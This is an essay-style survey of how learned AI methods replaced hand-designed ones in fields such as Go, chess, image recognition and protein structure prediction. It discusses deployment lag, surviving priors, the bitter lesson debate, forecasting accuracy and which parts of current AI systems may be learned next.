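The same keyword can mean different things in different fields. Méndez Isla and colleagues had to ignore "neural network" in neuroscience, where it can refer to actual brains, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is a liver enzyme. A search can also cover years before a term existed. Ahmed and Wahed found no mention of "generative adversarial network" before 2012, but researchers invented the design and its name in 2014. Studies also disagree about which methods count as AI or machine learning. Méndez Isla and colleagues include logistic regression in machine learning, while Castro-Torres and colleagues treat it as a non-AI method.

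Counting papers that mention AI can overstate how many use it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that "artificial intelligence" appeared in about 50 papers in the journal *Nature* in 2015 and more than 700 in 2025, but these include papers about AI's effects on society. Searching only abstracts can undercount use, because authors often leave routine tools out of them. In the whole PLOS ONE sample, 7.6% of articles mentioned AI methods they used in the full text, but only 2.1% did so in the abstract.

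Papers also exaggerate fashions. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI receive more citations than other papers, and that journals retract them more often in most fields. They consider the extra citations unwarranted. A researcher who wants citations may therefore choose a neural network where an older method would work as well.

Ahmed and Wahed note that most companies disclose research only when they expect to benefit. According to Koch and Peterson, OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3 in 2020. Companies also have little reason to write papers about old systems that still work, so researchers can appear to have abandoned a method that millions of people use every day. This happened with hybrid speech recognisers.

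### From benchmark to product

Figures for the share of production systems using learned methods at a given date are much harder to find than counts of papers. The deployment dates compared earlier give a rough estimate of how long deployment lagged behind benchmark results. In the seven fields that have reached a deployment crossover, the gap between the benchmark and deployment crossovers ranged from a few months in image recognition and translation to three or four years in protein structure, with a median of about two years.

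That figure describes prominent early users such as Google and ECMWF, so it is closer to the start of the substitution curve than to its midpoint. The curve is meant for many users who decide separately, so in some cases it doesn't fit. A company that runs a translation service can switch all its customers overnight, and Stockfish's users got the neural network when they downloaded the next version.

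### What slows users down

*Integration* is often the largest job, because other software and people rely on the old system's output. The housing company's rules for sorting messages also provide reasons, such as that a message went to repairs because it contained "leak". Employees may use those reasons to answer complaints. If a new classifier gives only a score, the company could have to change its complaints procedure even if the classifier makes fewer errors. Integration takes little work when the new part produces the same kind of output as the old one, as the first deep networks in speech recognisers did.

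Staff need time to learn the new system's weaknesses. An experienced forecaster knows when to distrust the physics-based model, and running a learned model beside it lets forecasters find out when to distrust that one too. An organisation also needs people who can train and repair a network. Ahmed and Wahed point out that much of this skill came from experience and was not written down, so universities could not quickly produce more experts. Large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

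In aviation and medicine, a regulator may have to approve a system before anyone can use it. This *certification* favours the existing system, which has already passed. The usual rules for aircraft software require developers to trace the code back to written requirements. They can do this for a hand-written rule, but the individual weights in a network don't correspond to requirements. Retraining the network after approval may mean repeating part of the process.

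Old hardware can be worth keeping even when it is no longer worth buying. Suppose an old machine and its replacement each cost £150,000 and last five years, which works out at £30,000 a year. Running costs are £40,000 a year for the old machine and £20,000 for the new one. A first-time buyer would pay a total of £70,000 a year for the old machine or £50,000 for the new one, and so chooses the new one. Someone who already owns a working old machine with no resale value keeps it, because running it costs £40,000 a year and switching would cost £50,000.

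Owners who wait for their equipment to wear out limit how fast learned methods can spread. If machines last ten years and their ages are evenly spread, a tenth of them are replaced each year. The learned method's share then takes eight years to go from 10% to 90%, even if every buyer chooses it from the first day.

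## What human design survives inside the learned systems?

When a field switches to a learned method, much of people's knowledge of the problem survives in five parts of the software: the inputs, the structure of the network, the training data, the training goal, and the search or selection that a program runs around the finished network. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of each in AlphaFold 2, which won the 2020 protein contest.

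| Place | Example in AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Sequences of related proteins, which standard search programs find and line up |
| Network structure | "Triangle" steps, which use what the network has worked out about amino acids A and B, and about B and C, to revise what it has worked out about A and C |
| Training data | Structures that an earlier version predicted for about 356,000 sequences, which supplied three-quarters of the final training examples |
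| Training goal | An error measure that lines up the predicted and true structures on one amino acid after another, so that each part has to be right as seen from its neighbours |
| Search around the network | Five trained networks, from which the program picks the most confident prediction |

After that selection, AlphaFold 2 runs a procedure called relaxation, which slightly adjusts the positions of the atoms according to physical equations. Relaxation removes impossible bonds but does not make the structure more accurate on the usual scores. It is a fully engineered method, whereas most of the table's entries are priors.

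Other fields have examples too. Stockfish's threat inputs belong in the first row. The reanalysis data used to train weather models and the program that generates TabPFN's synthetic training tables belong in the third.

### Does enough data make convolution unnecessary?

Convolution is the best-studied prior in AI. Suppose a network layer turns a 224 × 224 image into a grid of the same size. With a separate weight for each pair of input and output points, it would need 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, weights. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the input and uses the same nine weights everywhere.

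This builds in two assumptions. One is locality, meaning that nearby points matter most to each other. The other is *translation equivariance*, meaning that shifting the picture before applying the layer gives the same result as shifting the output afterward, except at the edges.

f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x))

A network that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner can therefore recognise it in any other.

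Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested whether a network could learn such things for itself. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into squares, typically 14 rows of 14. At each layer, the representation of every square can use information from every other square, near or far, with weights that depend on what the squares contain. A list of trainable numbers marks each square's position, but before training these numbers carry no information about which squares are neighbours.

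The network learned much of the missing geometry during training. Neighbouring squares ended up with similar position numbers, and parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby squares, as a convolution does. In one test, a network with no position numbers got 61.4% of pictures right, and one with learned position numbers got 64.2%. A network given the rows and columns in advance got 64.0%.

But learning the geometry took a lot of pictures. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, the standard convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both kinds on portions of a Google collection of 303 million pictures. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took a similar amount of computation to run when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained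 on 90 million or more. With the full collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet, and took about a quarter as much computing time to train.

Their results also show how much compute each design needed when data was plentiful. The hybrid in the table put a transformer on top of a convolutional network. Compute is in units of 10^18 operations.

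| Accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet | Hybrid | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80.7% | 96 | – | 55 |
| About 85% | 563 | 106 | Between 224 and 783 |
| About 87.1% | 3,306 | 1,668 | 1,567 |

The hybrid's advantage over the pure transformer was large at 85% and gone by 87%. The ResNets needed about twice as much compute as the transformers at both ends of the table, so the efficiency gap on this test was a roughly constant factor.

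*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined a decade of separate improvements in a purely convolutional network and found it competitive with the leading vision transformers of the time. Many people had concluded that transformers scale better than convolutional networks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, makes this claim and supports it with transformers' margin over ResNets, which dated from 2015.

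In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained NFNet, a newer convolutional design, on about 4 billion pictures. The compute figures are in hours on one core of a Google TPU-v4 chip.

| Network | Training compute (core-hours) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 120,000 | 90.2% |
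| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A further training technique raised the convolutional network's score to 90.4%. Other groups had trained the transformers on a slightly different version of the collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated how long that training would have taken on their own chips. NFNet had been optimised for those chips and performs less well on others. The test also had little room left to show improvement, since more than doubling the compute raised the transformer's score by only a quarter of a point. Still, these results make it unlikely that convolution itself limited the older networks. As with the routing solvers, researchers had compared the new method with a weak version of the old one.

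In most of the more recent work, too, a network's built-in assumptions matter less as training grows. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks with the brain's visual system. After very little training, a convolutional design modelled on that system matched it well, while vision transformers lagged. The gap narrowed with more training, and transformers could overtake the convolutional design. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares networks that sort microscope pictures of cells. Earlier training on other pictures mattered more than the type of network, though the best single network was still convolutional.

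Results in image generation, scored by FID (lower is better), conflict. *Dual-Rate Diffusion* (2026) reports that purely convolutional networks reduced the computation in part of an image generator by up to 20 times but never got below an FID of 3, significantly worse than transformer-based ones. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced the attention steps of another generator with a convolution redesigned to borrow features of attention, which improved its FID from 8.01 to 7.15 and made it run 18% faster. The two designs are therefore becoming harder to tell apart.

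### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA, RNA and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes what the developers removed from AlphaFold 2.

| Assumption in AlphaFold 2 | In AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Related sequences contain information about shape | Kept, but only four small blocks of the network process them |
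| Relations among any three parts must be consistent | Largely unchanged, in 48 blocks |
| Each amino acid has a rigid backbone, with side chains that turn about their bonds | Dropped; the network places every atom separately |
| Rotating the whole molecule must not change its predicted shape | Dropped from the network's structure |
| Impossible bonds deserve a penalty in training | Dropped |

A diffusion process replaced the lower three. In training, the network receives atom positions with random errors added and must predict the true ones. It learns how neighbouring atoms bond from small errors and the overall shape from large ones.

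Some of the knowledge removed from the network came back in the training data and in the selection of results. AlphaFold 3's training rotates and shifts the molecules at random, so the data now supplies the symmetry that used to be built into the network. The diffusion process also tended to produce neat but false structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The developers countered this by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, an older system with the built-in geometry, to the training data. Because AlphaFold 3 can still produce a mirror-image arrangement of atoms or make molecules overlap slightly, the developers run it several times and choose among the results.

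Abramson and colleagues could drop the rigid frames and the rotation rule, though not the related sequences, partly because rotation is easy to teach. If a structure is correct, so is every rotated copy, and a program can generate any number of copies. Most of the network also works with relations between pairs of amino acids or atoms, which stay the same when the molecule turns, so only the last stage had much to learn about rotation. They had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's last stage reduced accuracy only slightly. The rigid frames had also become a problem because they describe amino acids, and a drug molecule has none.

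Related sequences are different because they are evidence about the particular protein, and no program can produce them by transforming a known structure. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 of them and improved little beyond about 100. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases, the average score on proteins from the 2020 contest fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins were barely affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold 3 depends on the number of related sequences about as much as AlphaFold-Multimer did, although it has a smaller stage for processing them.

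The triangle steps survived for another reason. The same geometric rules apply to three atoms in a drug as in a protein, so this prior stayed true when the task widened. The steps also specify only which information the network combines, and the network learns in training what to do with it.

Developers have since found that they need less of this human design. AlphaFold 2 had two kinds of triangle step, attention and multiplication. Jumper and colleagues got accurate structures with either alone, but better ones with both. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) switched off parts of an open copy of AlphaFold 2. Skipping triangle attention had little effect, while skipping triangle multiplication worsened predictions much more for some proteins than for others. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*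 (2025) accordingly builds a simpler network around multiplication.

In *Triangles Are All You Need* (November 2026), Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues still called triangle steps core operations in protein models, and they aimed to reduce the computation these steps require. In the usual versions, computation grows with the cube of the molecule's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. With their replacement, TriHyena, going from 500 to 1,000 amino acids multiplies it by about 4.4.

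### Are language models a case of the bitter lesson?

Language models have few built-in rules of grammar, but they train on text that people wrote. In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

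Anna Rogers develops the point about human knowledge in the ICLR Blogposts essay on the "loophole" in Sutton's argument. It has four main premises:

1. In games, a program can generate as much good data as it needs. Text has to come from people, and developers must take what exists.
2. Language models improve by using more text as well as more compute, so scaling them up increases their dependence on people.
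3. Text written by a model doesn't remove this dependence, because the model learned from people too. As the slides for the ICLR Blogposts essay put it, synthetic text can teach a format, such as a summary, but can't supply the facts in it.
4. Developers now choose training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, with hundreds of examples now standing in for each rule.

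Rogers concludes that the success of language models comes from the scale of human data as well as from computation. A system must depend on human data when human knowledge is a large part of what it models.

The best reply is that Sutton's 2019 essay criticised a different practice, that of researchers building in their own knowledge of a problem. Rogers accepts that the essay says this. A language model learns how English verbs work from text written for other purposes, not from rules that someone at an AI company wrote down. That makes it a learned method even though its examples came from people. ImageNet's pictures had human labels too, and Sutton counted computer vision among his examples of success.

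This reply works for most of the training text but less well for the fourth premise. Someone who selects examples to teach a particular skill uses knowledge of the task, much as someone writing rules does. Rogers also cites OpenAI's exclusive access to problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as a sign that using task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy. That is weak evidence, since she also reports that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access.

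The third premise is strongest for facts that a computer cannot check, such as what happened in a town last week. It is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can test whether a new answer is right. Sutton himself treats mathematics as closer to planning than to learning about the world.

Sutton and Patel disagree about what should come next, though both expect learning from experience to use most of the compute. Patel thinks a language model is a good place to start because it gets some answers right from the beginning, and training can then reward those. Sutton replies that a prior has to be about something, and that a model trained on text, which records what people said, has no goal by which to judge its own answers. He adds that starting with human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad" in practice, and speculates that this is because researchers get locked into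 it.

Game programs have not always learned without human knowledge. DeepMind and Stockfish's developers both first trained their networks on data that drew on human knowledge, and later replaced it with data from self-taught programs. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel argues that imitation and learning from reward complement each other. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

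If Sutton is right, a system that learns mainly from experience will overtake systems built on language models, and training on human text will turn out to have been a handicap. Patel's view implies that the winning system will have started as a language model. Rogers predicts that better language systems will keep needing new contributions from people, partly because the world changes and partly because no amount of training text covers every rare pattern of language. Rogers therefore wants methods that trace a model's output to the people whose work it used, to give those people a reason to contribute more.

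### Does a prior speed learning or cap it?

A prior can help at every scale, help only at first, or eventually limit a system's performance. To find out which, researchers can train the system with and without the prior at several compute budgets, tune both versions equally well, and divide the error without the prior by the error with it at each budget.

- **Steady and above 1:** the prior reduces the error by a constant factor.
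- **Rising:** the prior becomes more valuable with scale.
- **Falling towards 1:** training is learning what the prior supplied.
- **Below 1 and still falling:** the prior is capping the system.

Two studies of rotation symmetry gave different answers. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. The version with built-in symmetry had lower error than the version without it, by a similar factor at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. When data was scarce, the version without it could catch up by training long enough on rotated and shifted copies of the data.

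In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four networks on up to 34 million examples and found a growing advantage in predicting the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent for compute | Error reduction with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
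| MC-EGNN | Symmetry, using simple arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetry, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Symmetry, with finer detail about directions | 0.403 | 60% |

According to the fitted curves, the plain network's error is 1.3 times that of eSEN at 10^15 operations, 2.4 times at 10^16 and 4.4 times at 10^17. Neither training the plain network on rotated copies nor adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry changed its exponent.

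This is an exception to the idea that scale makes priors unnecessary. It fits a remark by the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, quoted by Nielsen, that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. But the networks differ in more than symmetry, and part of the advantage probably comes from a richer description of geometry. Raising eSEN's level of directional detail improved its exponent, even though the symmetry was present at every level. The models also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and the curves may change at larger scales.

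For convolution, the ratio depends on who trained the networks. In 2020 it seemed to fall below 1 as the number of pictures grew, which looked like a cap. With Smith and colleagues' better convolutional network, the ratio was about 1.01 at the largest comparable budget, so convolution no longer gave much of an advantage but wasn't a cap. A ratio below 1 is therefore convincing evidence of a cap only if someone has tried hard to improve the version with the prior.

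The test also has to include the cases that users will want the system to handle next. On proteins alone, AlphaFold 2's amino-acid frames might have kept a ratio slightly above 1 at any budget. But the frames limited which molecules the system could handle, and that limit would have shown up only when somebody tried to add a drug.

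## Could past changeovers have been predicted?

People who extrapolated from measured ratings sometimes came within a year or two of the right date, while those who went by how hard a task seemed did much worse and were sometimes decades too early or too late. Even the good forecasts gave little indication of which method would win.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, 1997, quoted by Thompson and colleagues). It took less than nineteen years. Three weeks after Hut's remark, Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players of an online betting game gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020.

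The same year, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur grade. According to computer-go.info, the researcher John Tromp thought the answers were too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted and lost. But *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that the program Zen beat Tromp by three games to one in January 2012, only about a year after the bet's deadline.

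David Levy, a chess master who had won two bets against chess programs, assesses his own predictions in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. He correctly named 1997 as the year a program would beat the chess champion, but expected Go to take until about 2035. He reasoned that strong Go players often cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers could not extract their knowledge. His argument was sound for engineered programs but did not apply to a network that learned from the players' moves.

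By 2014 Go programs were far stronger, yet Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, still guessed that beating professionals without a handicap would take perhaps ten years. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, suggested that randomness might let computers master the game. They were half right, since AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but also needed neural networks. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) said that experts had expected such a program to take at least another ten years.

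Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, objects that nobody had rigorously polled experts on when a program would beat the best human Go players. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that it would happen in 2015. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most.

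In other fields, some forecasters expected too much. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a program would be chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, and Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought even that figure was generous because IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat one man. Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has since admitted the mistake.

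| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: chess champion by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| 1980s | Levy: chess champion in 1997 | 1997 | None |
| 1997 | Hut: Go in a hundred years or more | 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
| 1997 | Betting game: 60% chance of a Go champion before 2020 | 2016 | Favoured the right side |
| After 1994 | Levy: Go champion in about 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
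| 2011 | Yamashita: Go in 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Coulom: Go in about ten years | 2015–16 | About 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling: Go within five years | 2016 | Correct |
| 2016 | Hinton: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Not yet | At least 5 years too early |
| 2024 | AI researchers' median: a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | 2026 | About 28 years too late |

The chess, radiology and mathematics forecasts are about machines overtaking people, so they are only indirect evidence about learned methods replacing engineered ones. The radiology forecast also concerns a whole job, and a program can beat doctors on a scan-reading test long before hospitals could do without the doctors.

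Progress in computer chess was unusually easy to extrapolate because the programs' ratings rose steadily, as AI Impacts found. Deep Blue's designers used a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, which is not far from what Thompson and colleagues later measured.

Forecasts can be wrong even when the trend is clear. In spring 2012, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* recorded a poll in which 22 of 27 Go players expected a program to hold a 7-dan rank on KGS, a popular Go server, within two years. The program Zen first reached that rank, briefly, in January 2016.

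### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

The mathematics forecast in the table comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored it along with 18 months of other predictions. The public underestimated AI progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

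Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, which makes steady improvement look abrupt.

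Forecasters who start from a very fast scenario can still overshoot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this estimate to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

Todd's evidence covers one short period in which a single acceleration surprised many people, so their errors are far from independent. It is a good reason to distrust forecasts that benchmark scores will rise slowly, but a weaker reason to expect earlier deployment.

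### How surprising was AlphaGo?

Brundage argues that AlphaGo's jump looks smaller after allowing for hardware, data and effort. Fifteen to twenty people built it, compared with one or two for Facebook's rival program, and they trained it on a large collection of human games. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its October 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

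DeepMind's published ratings make it possible to check the hardware part of the argument.

| Program | Processors | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 | – |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,211 |

Brundage compares Crazy Stone with the one-GPU version of AlphaGo and calls AlphaGo "only slightly higher". On that comparison, hardware accounts for about four-fifths of AlphaGo's lead, though the remaining 252 rating points still give it an expected score of 81%. If the two-GPU version is used instead, hardware accounts for only a third. The two-GPU version seems the fairer comparison, because the second GPU added 557 points and the next six added only 152, which suggests that a single GPU was limiting the search.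 Both fractions are rough, because the ratings for one and two GPUs come from a separate test with less time per move.

Brundage also writes, incorrectly, that AlphaGo beat every earlier program even without tree search. The move-choosing network alone was rated 1517, well below Crazy Stone. The version that did beat the older programs, rated 2177, used tree search without random playouts.

Later versions of AlphaGo are further evidence against hardware as the main explanation. According to Okun, the version that played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 needed a tenth of the computation of the one that beat Lee Sedol. Brundage had proposed learning from self-play alone as a test of how far AlphaGo depended on human games. *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (World Economic Forum, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero passed this test in October 2017, beating the original 100–0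 with less computing power.

Team size is harder to adjust for, since no rating exists for a version of AlphaGo built by two people. Brundage judges overall that the win came perhaps a few years earlier than the reported trend implied. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* sets out the opposite view, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AlphaGo broke the trend even though it contained little new technology.

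Much of this dispute depends on which years are used to measure the trend. Okun reports that the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui could give the previous best programs a four-stone handicap, worth about four amateur grades. Zen had gained four grades between 2009 and 2012, so at that pace AlphaGo was about three years ahead. But the best programs gained only about one grade from 2012 to January 2016, and at that slower pace four grades would have taken around 15 years.

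Brundage's own forecast did well. The day before the Lee Sedol match, he extended the relation between GPUs and rating to five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating near Lee's, about 3500.

### A forecast from 2012

Someone applying the crossing-curves model to Go in early 2012 would have treated the human champion as the incumbent. The champion's curve is roughly flat, so the forecast depends only on the programs' strength and rate of improvement. Zen's KGS rank was 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. A top professional is about 9-dan on computer-go.info's conversion.

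Some players thought Zen's 5-dan rank on the server corresponded to only 3-dan in European tournaments, so the table includes both starting points. The slowest pace is measured from a 1997 match result that put the best program at about 6-kyu, six grades below 1-dan.

| Assumed pace | Grades per year | Date if Zen was 5-dan | Date if Zen was 3-dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's best year | 2 | 2014 | 2015 |
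| Zen's average since 2009 | 1.3 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Zen's last two years | 1 | 2016 | 2018 |
| Best programs since 1997 | 0.7 or 0.6 | 2017 | 2022 |

The range runs from 2014 to 2022, a span of eight years for an event four years away. Its middle is close to the true date, partly by luck. The programs whose progress it extrapolates soon began improving more slowly. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, they still needed a four-stone handicap to beat top professionals in 2012 and 2013, and Crazy Stone lost an even match to a strong amateur in 2014. A forecaster who updated the calculation in 2014 would probably have moved the date later, making the forecast less accurate. Neural networks, which are absent from the 2012 data, then provided the remaining improvement.

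In chess, the model would have failed. If KnightCap was rated about 2200 in the late 1990s and Giraffe about 2400 in 2015, learned programs had gained about 12 points a year, while engineered programs had gained 38 or more. The gap was widening, so the model would have predicted that learned programs would never catch up. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, using a different design and far more training than the earlier learned programs.

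### The missing failures

The eight changeovers compared earlier were chosen because a learned method came out ahead, so their 100% success rate can't be used to estimate a new field's chances. The forecasts we know about are also a selective sample. People remember Hut's remark because it was so wrong, and AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions. It finds that one in five of the settled ones came true, but quieter forecasters may have done better.

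A fair sample would start from a list of tasks chosen without knowing the results, such as every task that had a regular contest or accepted test in 2000. For each task, researchers would look for the first serious learned attempt, using a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring a published comparison with the incumbent method. They would then follow every attempt to the present, including abandoned ones. NeuroGo, a neural-network Go program from 1996, would count as an early attempt that did not win. Finding such cases takes a lot of work because people seldom write up a method that lost.

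Estimates of how long older methods last have to include the fields where those methods are still ahead. Suppose the list contains 40 fields where somebody first tried a learned method 20 years ago. In 12 of them the learned method won, after ten years on average, and in the other 28 the older method is still ahead. Counting only the 12 gives an average wait of ten years. But people tried learned methods for a total of 120 years in those 12 fields before they won, and for 560 years in the other 28, which makes one changeover for about every 57 years of trying.

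### Early signs

The same caution applies to warning signs, because a sign is useful only if it is less common in fields where learned methods did not take over. The past changeovers do at least show which signs appeared first.

| Sign | Seen before the crossover | Absent or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A learned part already improves a hybrid | Go, translation, protein structure, end-to-end speech | Chess, images, weather, tabular data |
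| Tests show the learned method's error still falling with more data | End-to-end speech on public recordings | Other fields, where the known tests came too late or did not exist |
| A large new dataset | Images, weather, translation | Chess, Go, protein structure, tabular data |
| The incumbent gains little except from tuning | Images, Go, arguably tabular data | Chess, speech, protein structure, weather |

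The most useful sign that a learned method will replace an engineered one seems to be a learned part that already works inside a hybrid. In Go, this sign appeared a little over a year before the changeover. Programmers began trying deep networks in late 2014, and in the months before AlphaGo's announcement, Facebook's program gained two or three grades and Zen started improving again. In translation, the sign appeared about five years ahead. It can also be a false alarm. Networks help logic solvers choose what to try next, for example, but they have not replaced the engineered solvers.

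Large datasets became available about three years before learned methods took over in images, weather and translation. Nobody seems to have counted the large datasets that were not followed by a changeover, so the false-alarm rate could be high. A fall in the learned method's error as training data grows is closer to the cause, but Koehn and Knowles published their curves for translation only after neural systems had overtaken the older ones. To help predict a changeover, such curves have to be measured while the learned method is still behind.

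A stalled incumbent is a poor requirement, because learned methods passed several incumbents that were still improving.

Chess showed none of the four signs. The warning came from Go, where AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 21 months before DeepMind announced that a closely related design had beaten Stockfish.

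## Which hand-designed parts of current AI systems may be learned next?

A language model learns language mostly from training, but people still design several of the parts that make training possible. They also design the software that turns a finished model into an *agent*, a program that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The prompts and control code around agents will probably change first, because AI systems have already begun to write and improve them.

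| Part | What it determines | Usual choice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Where to cut text into units | Byte-pair encoding |
| Architecture | How the network's layers combine information | Variants of the Transformer |
| Optimiser | How far to change each weight after a batch of examples | AdamW or Muon |
| Reinforcement-learning update rule | How rewards change the model's behaviour | Formulas that people wrote |
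| Data mixture | How much of the training text is code, mathematics or web pages | Proportions that people choose, often after small trial runs |
| Grading criteria | What counts as a good answer | Tests, written guidelines and human preferences |
| Prompts and control code | What an agent sees, which tools it can use and when it stops | Mostly hand-tuned code |

People can stop designing a part in two ways. They can replace it with trained weights, as Stockfish's developers did with its evaluation function. Or they can keep it as ordinary code but have an AI system write it, with versions selected by their test scores. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and which uses a search much like the one that produced the bin-packing rules. Google said that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23%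 faster, which shortened their training by 1%. AI-written code is therefore already used in training a leading model, though in a part that affects only speed.

### Tokenisers

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single bytes, which in English are single characters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text. If "t" and "h" are often adjacent, "th" becomes a unit, and later perhaps "the". *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 units, which average about 4.57 bytes of English each. The units come from data, but people chose the merging rule, and the language model cannot revise the result. A model could read bytes directly, but it would have more than four times as many units to process.

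Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let training decide where to cut. In their design, H-Net, a small network turns each byte into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The program compares the lists for neighbouring bytes, using a similarity s that runs from −1 to 1, and calculates

p = (1 − s) / 2

The program starts a new chunk wherever p is at least 0.5. If the similarity is 0.8, p is 0.1, so the two bytes stay together. If the similarity is −0.4, p is 0.7, so the program cuts between them. A much larger network then processes one item per chunk. A two-level version groups the chunks into bigger chunks.

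Hwang and colleagues trained every model in the table on the same text with about the same compute, roughly 10^21 operations each. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| How the model divides text | Bits per byte | Average score on seven tests | Text needed to overtake BPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.730 | 55.5% | – |
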